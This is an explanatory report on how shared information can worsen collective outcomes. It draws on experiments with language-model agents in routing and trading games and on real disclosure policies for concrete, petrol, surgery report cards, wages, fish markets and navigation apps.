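The two roads' travel times always add up to 120 minutes, so an agent could work out yesterday's time on the other road from its own. The first three broadcasts therefore gave a careful agent no new facts, and the differences in their results come from how the model responded to the wording.

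The warning predicted a rush to the emptier road, but broadcasting it led nearly every agent to avoid that road, so the rush never came. The next day's message named the same road, and the agents avoided it again. In one run, 89% of the reasons the agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, though a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision.

This outcome is not an equilibrium. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, but an agent that switched alone would need only 26.4. The agents still stayed stuck in all ten runs when Ezaki and colleagues continued them to day 100. In smaller groups of 20, the few agents that tried the emptier road and had a fast trip went back to the crowded one the next day.

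Giving the agents more information did not always shorten their trips. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning cut the median trip from 95 to 86 minutes, but adding them to the plain tip raised it from 64 to 80, because too many agents then followed the tip.

### Warning only some of the drivers

In groups of 20 agents, Ezaki and colleagues gave some the tip and warning and the rest yesterday's travel times.

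| Agents warned | Median travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 |
| 5 | 65 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 15 | 80 |
| 20 | 95 |

Agents that see travel times choose the emptier road about 70% of the time, which is a little too often, while warned agents choose it only about 4% of the time. If about 30% of agents get the warning, the two errors roughly cancel, and on average close to half of all agents choose the emptier road. Liu and colleagues also found that informing only some drivers was best, but the informed drivers in their model knew something useful about the roads, whereas the gain here comes from mixing two groups that make opposite mistakes.

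### Other models, and more reasoning

The warning also made agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the emptier road more often. It lengthened their average trip by only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively, partly because these models already avoided that road with the tip alone. None of their runs met Ezaki and colleagues' full definition of being stuck on one road.

Letting a model reason before it answers had mixed effects. Warned GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 70 to 75 minutes with reasoning turned on, compared with about 92 without it. But when a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, used its standard reasoning setting, the plain tip led to trips of about 92 minutes even without the warning. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied a related problem, in which agents compete for a shared resource without knowing its capacity.

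### People who share the road with agents

The all-human groups averaged about 62 minutes whether they saw travel times or the tip and warning. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the tip and warning. People differed from one another much more than the agents did, and each person's habits were steadier. Of 100 warned agents, 98 followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of days, compared with 11 of 120 warned people.

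Another 240 people then played in groups of 20 that included both people and AI agents. Everyone got the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many.

| Agents in the group | People's average trip (minutes) | Agents' average trip (minutes) | Group average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 44 | 80 | 71 |

People learned to take the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents in the group, they chose it 91% of the time. They didn't need to know who the agents were, and their guesses about the share of agents averaged between 63% and 69% whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%. But five people can't even out the traffic when 15 agents all take the same road. A 15–5 split gives trips of 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people, close to what each experienced.

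People in these groups were better off than people in all-human groups, while the agents were worse off. If agents like these made choices for customers, the customers would be stuck in traffic instead. However, people were not assigned entirely at random to groups with different numbers of people, because the groups with more people filled first.

### Shared mistakes and bad equilibria

The kind of harm depends on whether the agents are in equilibrium. Those on the crowded road are not, so they are making a mistake that more varied models or better reasoning might fix. The fishing crews are in equilibrium, and better reasoning may make matters worse in cases like theirs.

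Both kinds of harm appear in an experiment reported in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025). Eighteen agents using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose routes for 40 rounds, in a copy of a 2009 experiment with people. On a network with two separate routes, drivers split evenly in equilibrium, and each has a travel cost of 300. A second network adds a free link between the routes, as in Braess's example. In equilibrium, every driver on this network uses the link and has a travel cost of 360.

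Goodyear and colleagues varied how they described past rounds to the agents. Agents got either a full transcript or a short summary. They saw either their earnings or their *regret*, which is how much more the best route would have earned. They also saw either everyone's choices or only their own.

| What agents saw of past rounds | Average number using the link (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Transcript, earnings, everyone's choices | 4.7 |
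| Summary, earnings, everyone's choices | 10.9 |
| Summary, earnings, own choices | 15.9 |
| Summary, regret, own choices | 17.7 |
| People in the 2009 experiment | 14.8 |
| Equilibrium | 18 |

On the two-route network, agents with transcripts often made the same mistake and crowded onto one route, leaving only about 15% of drivers on the other. Summaries raised that share to about 40% and also raised earnings. On the network with the link, summaries again brought the agents closer to equilibrium, but this generally lowered their earnings because of Braess' paradox.

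Showing the agents less of what others had done also made their choices steadier. Goodyear and colleagues noticed that agents who saw everyone's choices tried to predict what the others would do next and often drew the wrong conclusion.

### Agents that buy and sell

In a market, an agent can use what it knows about others both to find a good trade and to demand a larger share of the gain. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models in simple markets and varied what each agent knew about the others.

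In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each name one price, all at the same time. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint between their two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Some agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, while others knew every exact value and cost. The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade the agents achieved.

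| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |

With exact information, sellers asked for more in all ten models and buyers offered less in nine. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and it costs the seller 60. If both know this and both name 80, they trade and each gains 20. If the buyer holds out for 70 and the seller for 90, they don't trade and lose the combined gain of 40. Either could have done better by accepting the other's price, so this outcome is a mistake rather than an equilibrium. Exact information also hurt pairs of different models. When Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with one another, all six combinations did worse, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

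In two-person bargaining over a single price, exact information mostly changed how the buyer and seller split the gain. When GPT-5.1 sellers made the only offer, exact information raised their average share from 69% to 97%. The higher share is close to the equilibrium, since a buyer whose only alternative is no deal gains by accepting almost any offer.

When two agents swapped two kinds of goods, exact information about each other's values lowered total gains from 98% to 91% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol but raised them from 72% to 86% for Claude Sonnet 5. In the markets where the second agent could gain more at the first one's expense, the second GPT-6 Sol agent gained 11 percentage points and the first lost more than 22.

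With ten kinds of goods, good trades were harder to find, and exact information helped nine of the ten models. When a mediator used exact information to propose trades that maximised the total gain, the outcome was also nearly the best possible. The same information can therefore help a mediator plan trades but hurt the market when the traders hold it themselves.

In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) found similarly mixed effects from showing agents one another's contributions, payments and fines. Group earnings were often lower when one free rider kept offering the leader small payments.

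### One algorithm for every employer

Shared information can also do harm when every user responds to it sensibly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. A firm can get its list from its own recruiter or from an algorithm that gives every client the same list.

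Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Recruiters and the algorithm both rank them with some error. In the Mallows model of these errors, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, by a factor of 2 for recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm. A recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

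| The firm's own list | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, each averages 6.19, less than the 6.21 they average with two recruiters. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the fishing game.

When both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas a second recruiter would give it a fresh opinion that may correct the first recruiter's mistake. If the algorithm were no more accurate than a recruiter, sharing it would lower the total value of the two hires from 12.42 to 12.14. Its greater accuracy raises the total to 12.39, which is still slightly less than with two recruiters.

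In this example, the harm arises only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, at least one firm does better to keep its recruiter, and above it, both firms gain. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in the Mallows model some level of accuracy is always harmful, whatever the candidates are worth and however good the recruiters are. With another common pattern of errors, firms lose nothing by sharing a list, and with a third, they can do better by sharing.

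The losses are usually small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the shared algorithm lowers the total value of hires by about 4%. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, the total value of hires in equilibrium is at least half of what the best choice of sources would achieve. This holds if no candidate has a negative value and each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without the second condition, the loss has no limit.

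Job applicants can suffer from a shared mistake even if firms don't compete. If every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant it underrates may find no job at all. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Bommasani and colleagues on how systems built from the same components reject the same people. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a single algorithm makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that the overall outcome is more efficient when employers' rankings are more alike, but that inequality can grow if the rankings agree more about some groups of applicants than about others.

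Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single system can avoid the loss of variety. A system that combines many separate algorithms can do at least as well as those algorithms would separately, and often better. In the hiring example, a vendor that gave each firm a separately produced list, as accurate as the shared one, would raise the total value of hires from 12.39 to 12.67.

AI agents may still all make the same choice at first, even when this lowers their payoffs. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets run by language models, describes experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which the payoffs rewarded making different choices. People varied their choices, but language models kept making similar ones. In the study's own freight market, agents made extremely similar choices on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on how prices, capacities and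 ratings responded.

### Better predictions that serve users worse

*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) shows that users can be worse off when competing companies all get better data. Its main example could describe three streaming services that each recommend either a comedy or a drama. 60% of users want a comedy and 40% want a drama. Users go to a service that recommends what they want, and each service tries to attract as many users as possible.

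1. At first the services can't tell users apart. In equilibrium, two recommend comedies and attract 30% of users each, while the third recommends dramas and attracts 40%. Every user finds a suitable service.
2. Better data then divides the users into two equal groups. In the first group, 60% want dramas, and in the second, 80% want comedies. A service with no competitors would now make mistakes for 30% of users instead of 40%.
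3. In the first group, the services still make different recommendations. In the second, all three recommend comedies, because a service that switched to dramas would attract 20% of the group instead of a third.
4. The drama lovers in the second group, who are 10% of all users, no longer find a suitable service.

Together, the services lose nothing, because they divide the same number of users as before. With m equally popular services and two possible recommendations, all the services recommend the same option whenever fewer than 1/m of a group of users want the other. The effect therefore requires at least three equally popular services, though it can occur with two if one is more popular. Perfect data would remove the harm, because nobody would get a wrong recommendation.

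Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated services competing to label photographs. Some image-recognition networks that made fewer errors for a single service left users worse off when several services competed.

The harm also depends on users being able to find the service that suits them. If they instead chose a service at random and the services' recommendations stayed the same, the better data would reduce unsuitable recommendations from 47% to 33%.

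## What has happened when real markets and services were made more transparent?

Governments rarely choose at random who gets information, as a laboratory experimenter can, so economists look for places where a disclosure rule took effect earlier than elsewhere. They check whether prices, wages or deaths changed more there than in other places over the same period. This method, called *difference in differences*, is reliable only if these outcomes would have followed the same trend in both sets of places without the rule.

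### Prices that rivals can read

Danish concrete makers used to publish list prices and then give customers secret discounts, often of a quarter or more. The country's competition authority thought builders would get better deals if they could see what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices from 18 plants in three regions and publish them, plant by plant, about once a quarter. Average prices then rose by 15 to 20% within a year, while inflation was 1 to 2%, according to Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*

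They argue that publication helped the producers keep prices up. Suppose two producers each make a profit of 400 a month at a high price. One of them could offer secret discounts, take most of the other's customers and make 700. Once the rival notices, a year-long price war leaves each with 100 a month. The discounter gains 300 a month while the discounts stay secret and then loses 300 a month for a year, so discounting pays only if the rival takes more than a year to notice. If official figures would expose the discounts within six months, neither producer offers them.

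The details fit this account. The first figures came out on 8 April 1994. Around Aarhus, where the plants whose prices were published had nearly the whole market, prices rose by 20 to 25% between April and July. Prices at four plants there had differed from their average by up to 30% but ended up within about 2 to 4% of it, and the largest discounts disappeared. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were far apart and hardly competed.

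Construction was also recovering from a recession, which could have raised prices. But concrete output in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, and the plants had used only about 41% of their capacity in 1987, when output was over 50% higher. Wages barely changed and cement became cheaper. The main weakness is that Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 or from regions without publication, so they can't rule out that the recession had pushed prices unusually low and that some of the rise was a return to normal. The authority stopped publishing in 1996 after noticing that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because they had risen.

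Chile provides a better comparison because it introduced disclosure in stages. In 2012 it required petrol stations to post their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of any change. The website covered Santiago from March and the rest of the country by July. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, compared stations in six cities as the website reached them. Disclosure raised margins (the pump price minus the wholesale price and tax) by about 9%.

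Margins rose at all four big petrol brands, and Luco found no sign that a merger or shared ownership explained the increase. The estimate depends on statistical adjustments. The unadjusted average margin rose only about 3%, from 69.3 to 71.6 pesos a litre, and the rest of the effect appears after allowing for trends, costs and nationwide changes. The comparison group also shrank every time the website expanded, and disappeared in July. But using only data up to August 2012 gives nearly the same result.

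The effect varied with income. Margins rose by around 12% in the poorest areas and fell by 4% in the richest. Luco attributes this difference to how much drivers searched for prices, measured with location data from a smartphone app. Margins were lower where people searched a lot, as expected if stations there had to compete for informed customers. The evidence that search explains the difference is weak, because the app data can't distinguish drivers from station managers checking on their rivals, and because accounting for search left the estimated effect of income about the same size but less certain.

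Luco roughly estimates that the average station earned an extra $27,000 in 2013. A driver who always used the cheapest nearby station, instead of picking one at random, would have saved $8 to $38 a year.

Most of what drivers lost went to the stations. Suppose stations earn a margin of 70 pesos a litre, and a price rise of 6.5 pesos a litre cuts sales from 1,000 litres to 995. Drivers lose about 6,480 pesos and stations gain about 6,120, so their combined loss is only about 360 pesos. The same reasoning applies to Danish builders and concrete makers, though nobody measured how much building the higher prices prevented.

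Publishing prices has also helped buyers. Luco cites Rossi and Chintagunta's study of Italian motorways, where signs showing the prices at nearby petrol stations cut margins by 20%. In Israel, Ater and Rigbi found that supermarket prices fell several months after chains had to publish them online. Drivers can read a motorway sign without effort, whereas a website may mainly attract people with a lot of money at stake, such as station owners. The effects of publishing prices can also take a long time to appear. In Perth, Australia, stations had to report the next day's prices to the authorities, and Byrne and de Roos found that the stations took twelve years to learn to use the system to coordinate.

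### Why cartels sometimes want secrecy

*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) shows that a cartel can do better with less information about its members, contrary to what the concrete example suggests. Sugaya and Wolitzky study cartels whose members agree to stay out of each other's home markets.

Suppose invading a rival's market brings a one-off gain of 40 when demand there is strong and 10 when it is weak, and both are equally likely. Invading also ends the cartel, which costs the invader 30 in future profits. A firm that can't see demand in the rival's market expects to gain only 25, so it stays out. A firm that can see it invades as soon as demand is strong. Transparency makes cheating easier to detect, but it also lets firms see when cheating is most profitable. The second effect can matter more if firms would notice an invasion of their own market anyway.

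*Price Leadership and Uncertainty about Future Costs* (Lemus and Luco, 2020) reports that petrol stations' margins fell after Chile limited how much wholesale prices could change from week to week. Margins fell most where one station usually led the others' price changes, which suggests that more predictable costs made it harder for stations to coordinate their prices. The policy changed the costs themselves as well as what stations knew about them, so it is not a pure test of the effect of better information.

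Taking information away from one firm can also raise prices. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) studied petrol retailers that shared detailed, frequent price data. Competition weakened after an antitrust settlement ended one retailer's access. A retailer that can't follow its rivals' prices can't respond quickly to them, so it is committed to its own price. Its rivals know this and can charge more without expecting it to undercut them.

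### Surgeons and sick patients

In December 1990 New York began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients at each hospital, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill patients were, but surgeons can see warning signs that such adjustments miss. A surgeon can therefore lower her published death rate by turning away patients who are sicker than the adjustment allows for.

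Suppose a hospital operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 sicker ones, of whom 10% die. Its surgical death rate is 2.8%. If it refuses to operate on half of the sicker patients, the rate falls to 2%. But if 20% of those it refuses die without surgery, expected deaths among the same 100 people rise from 2.8 to 3.8. Care appears to have improved because the surgical death rate leaves out the patients who were refused.

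Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) avoided this problem in *Is More Information Better?* by following all elderly heart attack patients in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, whether or not they had surgery. Heart attacks are emergencies, so hospitals have little control over which patients arrive with one. The data covered about 1.8 million patients between 1987 and 1994, with patients in all other states as the comparison group.

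After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier than before, relative to those in other states. Their hospital use in the year before surgery was about 4 to 5% lower, but heart attack patients as a whole showed no such change. More heart attack patients had bypasses, and the increase was entirely among patients who had not been in hospital the year before.

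| Outcome within a year of a heart attack | Estimated effect of report cards |
|---|---|
| Bypass surgery, all patients | Up 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from 13.1% |
| Hospital spending, all patients | Up about 4% |
| Return to hospital with heart failure, healthier patients | Down about 0.2 points |
| Return to hospital with heart failure, sicker patients | Up about 2.1 points, from 9.4% |
| Death, all patients | Up about 0.45 points, from 33%, but only marginally significant |

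The report cards also did some good. Sicker heart attack patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues took as a sign that patients were finding hospitals better suited to them. But overall, spending rose and sicker patients did worse, so the researchers concluded that the report cards lowered welfare, at least in the short run. The small benefit to healthier patients did not make up for the harm to sicker ones, whereas the concrete makers gained most of what builders lost.

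Only two states introduced these report cards, so some other change in their heart care could have affected the results. When the study compared them only with New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland, the extra heart failure among sicker patients remained, but the rise in spending was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Doctors' accounts also support the explanation. In a survey by Schneider and Epstein, 63% of heart surgeons said that because of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypasses, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

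Later research is more favourable to report cards. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, found that Pennsylvania's surgeons also responded to learning how they compared with colleagues. Their response to new information unrelated to patient demand was four times as large as their response to profit. A report card shown only to surgeons might therefore keep much of the benefit while giving them less reason to refuse difficult cases.

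Publishing results by hospital instead of by surgeon might also help. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, points out that surgeons who are scored individually have a reason to avoid risky patients, whereas a hospital-level score encourages them to pass each patient to the most suitable colleague.

*Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) reports that systematic reviews find mostly positive effects of public reporting and possibly fewer deaths, but that the studies differ too much for a firm conclusion. A study covered by *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* found that death rates in Cleveland fell no faster under a public reporting scheme than in the rest of the state. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), a review of heart and chest surgery, finds modest improvements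 in some results, along with signs that surgeons avoid high-risk patients. Studies that count only patients who had surgery can't show whether those improvements outweighed any harm to the patients surgeons refused.

### What colleagues earn and what other employers pay

Pay transparency can lower or raise wages, depending on whose pay workers see. Suppose a firm has ten equally skilled workers on $20 an hour and one asks for $24. Agreeing costs the firm $4 an hour if pay is secret, but $40 if the other nine would find out and demand the same, so with transparent pay the firm refuses. The worker knows this, so she has less bargaining power than she would if pay were secret.

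Pakzad-Hurson and Cullen (2019), in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency in a Simple Labor Market*, found that wages in online markets for low-skilled temporary work were more equal but lower where workers could learn more about one another's pay. Employers also hired more people, and in a field experiment transparency raised their profits by 27%. In a 2023 paper, they studied US state laws that protect workers' right to ask about colleagues' salaries. As those laws spread, wages fell by about 2%, and by less where workers had little individual bargaining power.

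This is one of the clearest real cases of information hurting the group that receives it, since the workers are worse off on average. But their employers gain much of what the workers lose, and the additional hiring may leave the two groups, taken together, better off.

Telling workers what *other* firms pay seems to raise their pay. Since January 2021, Colorado has required employers to include expected pay in job advertisements. In *The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market*, Arnold, Quach and Taska (2025) found that the share of advertisements that included pay rose from about 35% to nearly 70%, while it stayed fairly steady in other states. Earnings that workers reported to the website Glassdoor rose by 1.3% relative to other states.

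Even employers that had always shown pay in their advertisements offered 3.6% more after the law. The law did not make them reveal anything new, so Arnold and colleagues conclude that they raised pay because they faced more competition. Existing employees gained as well as new ones, and the number of jobs did not fall.

Colorado raised its minimum wage on the same day, and the pandemic was disrupting labour markets. The law also required employers to tell staff about promotion opportunities. But official wage records from all the states and cities that had adopted such laws by mid-2024 also show a rise of 1.3%, so these circumstances probably don't explain the result. According to Bloomberg Law's *How Colorado's Salary Laws Sparked a Global Push for Open Pay* (2026), about a dozen other states have followed Colorado.

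### Fish prices and restaurant grades

The best-known case of information helping almost everyone comes from Kerala, in southern India. Fishing crews there used to sell their catch at their home beach without knowing prices elsewhere. Some threw away unsold sardines while buyers at a nearby beach went home with nothing. Mobile phone coverage reached different parts of the coast at different times between 1997 and 2001. Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, used these differences in timing to measure what happened when crews could call buyers before landing.

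Prices at different beaches became almost the same and waste disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose about 8%, and consumers paid about 4% less. Both could gain because fish that crews would once have thrown away now reached buyers. A public broadcast naming the best beach might have sent every boat there, but a crew that called a buyer could agree on a sale before heading to a beach. Srinivasan and Burrell (2013), in *Revisiting the Fishers of Kerala, India*, questioned how far the result applies to other fishing communities in the state.

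Restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County is another well-known success, but the evidence for it has held up less well. In 1998 the county began requiring restaurants to display their grades in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

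Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the last of these findings with better data. Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the grades were introduced. Illness then fell by similar amounts in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, so the fall in Los Angeles seems to reflect the end of the outbreak. The health benefit of the grades is therefore unproven, though this evidence does not show that they harmed anyone.

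### Navigation apps and side streets

Navigation apps are harder to evaluate because they spread through most cities gradually and at about the same time. The routing theorems show that telling drivers about more roads can slow everyone down. To find out whether the apps do this in practice, researchers need to know what traffic would have been like without them, so many use simulations.

*Quantifying the Sustainability Impact of Google Maps* (Arora and colleagues, 2021) estimates, from a simulation of Salt Lake City, that the app's users save 6.5% of their travel time on average, and that those it directs away from their usual route save 19.3%. Google's own researchers produced these figures, which don't cover the effects on other drivers or on people who live along the new routes.

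*Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Routing Applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) modelled traffic in the Los Angeles area, where some drivers used routing apps and the rest knew little about the smaller roads. As the share of drivers with apps grew, more traffic moved from motorways to those smaller roads. Drivers may gain from this while residents get more noise and danger, which travel times don't measure.

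In January 2018 Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, closed dozens of side streets to non-residents at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through them. The closure is evidence that drivers used the streets, but it doesn't show that total delay rose, since the same cars might otherwise have waited longer on the main roads.

An app company could measure total delay by changing its advice on randomly chosen days, for example by leaving out side streets, and recording the speeds of all vehicles in the area, including those without the app. Comparing users with non-users on the same day would not be enough, because the app's advice also affects non-users, who share the same roads.
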